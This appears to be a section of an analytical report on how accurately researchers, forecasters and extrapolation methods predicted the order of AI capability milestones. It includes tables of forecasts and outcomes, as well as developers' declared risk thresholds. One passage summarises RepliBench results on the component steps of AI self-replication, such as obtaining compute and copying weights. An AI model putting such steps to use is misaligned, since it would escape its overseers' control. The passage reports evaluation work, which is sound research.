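Both forecasts come from a survey of 352 researchers by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Random subsets of the researchers estimated when each of 32 milestones would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to. The table gives the year by which they saw a 50% chance for ten of them:

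| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | 1 | 1 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Probably not yet | 2 | 9–10 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert, using the web | 2023 | By early 2023 | 3 | 3–5 |
| Transcribe speech as well as a person | 2024 | By early 2023 | 4 | 3–5 |
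| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | 2021 | 5 | 2 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | Probably not yet | 6 | 9–10 |
| Write a high-school essay that gets high marks | 2026 | 2023 | 7 | 6 |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2028 | By early 2023 | 8 | 3–5 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | 2025 | 9 | 7 |
| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2026 at the earliest | 10 | 8 |

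The outcomes marked "early 2023" come from Levermore (2023), who checked all 32 milestones that February. The other dates are based on particular systems, such as Pluribus for poker, OpenAI's Codex for programs and GPT-4 for essays. DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its mathematics model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, well above the best student's score. The date for theorems is the least certain, because the milestone requires AI to think of the theorems as well as prove them. Laundry and LEGO count as unreached because robots still fail at most household tasks.

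The two rankings have a correlation of only 0.36, which rises to 0.83 without laundry and LEGO. On these ten milestones, researchers were good at ordering tasks that involve only text, sound or images, but they badly underestimated the difficulty of physical work, much as Moravec's observation would suggest.

Researchers made the same mistake in another survey three years later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in 2019 the median researcher gave a 58% chance that AI would assemble any LEGO set within ten years and a 55% chance that it would fold laundry, but only a 50% chance that it would translate as well as a person. Only 16 to 22 people answered each question, so the differences between these percentages mean little. Still, there is no sign that researchers expected the physical tasks to take much longer than translation.

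### All 32 milestones

Judging a ranking by only ten milestones with clear outcomes can make it look better or worse than it was. Levermore assessed all 32 milestones and judged that AI had reached 10 of them by February 2023. The researchers had expected about 9, so they had the overall pace about right at that point.

Levermore graded the researchers' forecasts with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. When Levermore randomly shuffled their forecasts among the milestones, the score was 0.31, which he takes as slight evidence that they knew which areas would progress fastest.

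The evidence is even weaker than that comparison suggests, because he tried only one shuffle. His published figures imply that the average score over all shuffles is about 0.27. A forecaster who gave every milestone the same 31% chance, and so made no claim about order, would also have scored 0.21. That forecaster would have needed to know in advance how many milestones AI would reach, but the matching score shows how little the Brier score depends on order here.

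A more direct test is to pair each of the 10 milestones that AI had reached with each of the 22 it had not, and check which one the researchers expected first. Of the 220 pairs, the median forecasts put 105 in the right order and 57 in the wrong order, and gave both milestones the same date in 58. Counting ties as half correct, the forecasts were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes, a result this good would still occur about 15% of the time.

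The figure for the full list stays at 61% when the physical tasks are left out. AI was also slower than expected at games. For example, researchers had expected it to beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds by 2019, but by Levermore's account it still hadn't in 2023. Leaving out both games and physical tasks raises the figure to 69%. Whole families of tasks were early or late together, and Levermore likewise finds that text and coding came sooner than expected and games and robotics later.

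His verdicts are partly subjective, and he puts the number of milestones reached at 7 to 15. The verdicts also depend on the cut-off date, since he counted school essays as unreached only weeks before GPT-4 was released.

### What researchers put last

There has been less time to check the forecasts in the 2023 edition of the survey, but the tasks its respondents expected last are already informative. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers about 39 tasks. They expected only a few to take more than ten years, including wiring a new house (17 years), researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper (19), proving publishable theorems (22) and solving a famous unsolved problem in mathematics (27).

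The mathematics task, which was forecast to come last of these, may have come first. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that researchers surveyed in December 2024 still expected it in about 2054. In September 2026 an AI system seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and doing so could take years. But Todd reports that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems, so the forecast looks far too late even if the prize proof fails. AI still looks a long way from wiring a house, which researchers had expected ten years before the mathematics.

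Researchers also expected their own job to be among the last automated. In 2016 they expected automating AI research to take another 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied, compared with 10 to 13 for truck driving and 31 to 46 for surgery. When respondents to the 2023 survey were asked to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics. None of these jobs is fully automated yet, so the forecasts are unresolved. But Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so AI research is unlikely to be automated that long after surgery.

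The 2023 survey predicted an order that was close to impossible. The forecast chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people reached 50% in 2047, but the chance that they could take over every occupation did not reach 50% until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. In the 2024 edition, the dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

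Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much. People considered four specific jobs before answering the question about occupations, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Some may also have been thinking about when employers would use the machines. Describing the same work as jobs instead of tasks moved the forecast by more than half a century. The way people are asked for probabilities also matters. People asked when the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50% gave answers averaging 17 years, while people asked for the chance by fixed dates implied 34. This effect distorts an order less, as long as it applies to every task about equally.

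### A forecast from a general score

A forecaster can predict the score on each benchmark by extrapolating a measure of general capability instead of asking people. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) drew a straight line through the best models' general scores over time, then fitted an S-curve relating general score to the score on a particular benchmark.

They tried two general scores: the first principal component of several benchmarks and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where users see answers from two models and pick the better one. A model's rating rises when it wins, and rises more when it beats a highly rated opponent.

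To test the method, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date and divided them into four groups. They fitted the curves to the earlier groups and predicted how the best models in the next group would do on six benchmarks. These were the typical errors, in percentage points:

| General score used | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
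| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| First principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Using a general score as an intermediate step improved predictions from release dates by a quarter to a third, as we would expect if a single ability underlies performance across tasks. But the best models are few by definition, and some of the test periods were only two months long, so the table provides little evidence about errors a year ahead.

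For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues started from release dates and used the Elo rating, since nearly all leading models had one. They forecast two versions of each score. The lower version assumed a simple setup with a few basic tools, and the higher one assumed the best publicly known setup. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, provides results to compare with the forecasts for January 2026:

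| Benchmark | Forecast, simple setup | Forecast, best setup | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% | 81% |
| Cybench (security challenges) | 55% | 66% | 82% |

The forecast for the best setup was 6 points too high in software, less than the typical error in the backtest, and 16 points too low in cyber. Pimpale and colleagues expected software to be 21 points ahead, but the two scores were almost equal.

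Their forecast dates for a 90% score allow the misses to be measured in months. They expected 90% on Cybench in December 2026. Their curve is a straight line in log-odds, so it implies a score of 82% in about July 2026. Opus 4.5 reached that score about seven months early. The same calculation for SWE-bench Verified gives October 2025 for a score of 81%, less than two months before the release of Opus 4.5.

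Differences in the tests don't explain why the cyber forecast was wrong. Anthropic leaves out some of Cybench's 40 challenges for technical reasons. Even if it had left out three that Opus 4.5 would have failed, the model's score on all 40 would still have been 76%. By July 2026, the best Cybench scores had reached about 93%, at least five months ahead of the forecast.

Flaws in SWE-bench Verified may explain the smaller miss in software. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved all 500 correctly might therefore score only about 84%, and a model that hadn't seen the answers may have been unable to reach 87%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would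 raise their scores.

The forecasts for the simple setup put software and cyber level, which was about right. The 21-point gap appeared only in the forecasts for the best setup, and it probably reflects where engineers had spent their time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software problems with Pimpale and colleagues' simple setup and 62% with the best public setup. Nobody had put that much work into Cybench. Later models could do more without a specially designed setup, so software's lead shrank.

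It is also possible that cyber skill grew faster than general capability during 2025. Two benchmarks at one date aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out the new reasoning models. The cyber forecast did turn out too low, but the software forecast did not.

They also forecast a score of 0.73 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems where 1 is the expert level, and expected models to reach 1 in about December 2026. The 95% interval for that date runs from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any outcome would fit the forecast.

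### The order in which thresholds were declared

Developers' safety policies provide another record of the order, at least for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has announced the most steps. Its system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex and its post *Path to Astra* give the first three dates below, and therandomarchivist reports the fourth:

| Date | Field | Level | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Biology and chemistry | High | ChatGPT agent |
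| February 2026 | Cybersecurity | High | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| September 2026 | Cybersecurity | Critical | GPT-6 Astra |
| November 2026 | AI self-improvement | High | GPT-6.2 Astra |

Dangerous biological skill was declared first, then hacking, then AI research, but the capabilities may not have arrived in that order. OpenAI made the first two declarations as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the models had reached the level. In biology, a model reaches the level when it can give novices meaningful help, and Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial that same summer did not clearly find such help.

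Evidence of what AI systems can actually do suggests a different order from OpenAI's list, where biology came first. AI agents have completed whole simulated cyberattacks, while the evidence of biological ability still comes mostly from written tests. Biology probably came first on the list because the possible harm is so large that OpenAI acted on weaker evidence.

The date also depends on where a company sets its threshold. If OpenAI had defined "High" for biology as completing the laboratory work, the declaration would have come later, or might not have happened yet. A "High" rating therefore doesn't mean the same amount of skill in every field. The two cyber ratings, which came seven months apart, are easier to compare because they concern the same field.

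Some capabilities have no declared threshold. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in April 2025. In June 2026 a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is stronger evidence of expert-level performance than exists for biology, but someone who followed only the declared thresholds would have missed it.

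The evidence on self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps running there, comes from tests of separate steps. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 kinds of task, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's weights. With ten attempts at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate above 50% on 15 of the 20 kinds, but on only 9 in their hardest versions. It had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. These results are from early 2025 and don't show whether any model can do the whole sequence, so self-replication has no clear place in the order yet.

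### Panels of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and events have already overtaken several of its forecasts. Todd, who is a member, compares them with the results:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (contest programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
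| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |

The forecasts missed by very different amounts. Mathematics was years ahead of them, since even Todd had not expected a FrontierMath score of 97% until 2030. The time horizon reached its forecast level about eight months early, and revenue did so at least five months early. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The panel's implied order was therefore wrong mainly because it put research-level mathematics too late.

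The time-horizon forecast shows how a panel can miss a trend that is already visible. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026. The best result when the survey began in April was 1.5 hours, so the forecast implies a doubling every 216 days, close to METR's average since 2019. At the faster rate METR had measured since 2023, the forecast would have been 5.8 hours. Todd says he made a similar mistake in early 2025, when he set his forecasts between the old trend and the new one.

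He also treated percentage points as equal steps. On the lower part of an S-curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A forecast that assumes the same gain in points each year will be much too low once scores on a benchmark start to rise.

This record may make forecasters look more pessimistic than they were. Before its deadline, a forecast can be proved too low, if the result has already passed it, but not too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, for example, may be too high. The forecasts that can be judged early are therefore mostly underestimates, and the full set will probably look more balanced.

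Forecasts of order can also be steadier than forecasts of dates. In August 2026, the most optimistic member of the AI Futures Project gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected one in 2027, following METR's assessment of Anthropic. One new estimate moved the date by more than a year but gave them no reason to expect AI to acquire research judgement before coding ability.

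### A scorecard

The three ways of forecasting have each had some success with the order:

| Approach | Right about the order | Wrong about the order | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index | Software and cyber scores level in a simple setup | Software far ahead of cyber in the best setup | Two benchmarks at one date |
| Task decomposition | Which occupations would use language models most | Exploitation as the weakest cyber skill, a year before it advanced most | One ranking of 141 occupations and one of four cyber skills |
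| Expert judgement | School essays before contest mathematics, and coding before research judgement | Laundry and house wiring before research mathematics | 32 milestones from 2016 and a few later questions |

There are fewer independent cases than the totals suggest. The 141 occupations mostly test whether desk work comes before manual work, and the 32 milestones fall into perhaps four or five groups of related milestones. Other forecasts are hard to grade, because the phase-by-phase estimates for ransomware describe a gang without AI and most of the four-ability model's dates are still in the future. The experts asked about biological risk expected a much shorter gap between success on written tests and success in the laboratory than there has been.

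The approaches were also tested on different questions, so the table can't show which is best. Predicting whether essays or contest mathematics will come first is much easier than ordering two benchmarks on which models have similar scores. A fair comparison would test all three approaches on the same list of tasks.

Choosing cases after the outcomes are known makes all of this evidence less reliable. For ten milestones from 2016, leaving out two physical tasks turned a weak correlation into a strong one, but leaving out the physical tasks from the full list made no difference. Successful forecasters are also easier to remember than unsuccessful ones. There are only six possible orders for biology, cyber and AI research, so ten people guessing at random would have an 84% chance of including at least one who was right.
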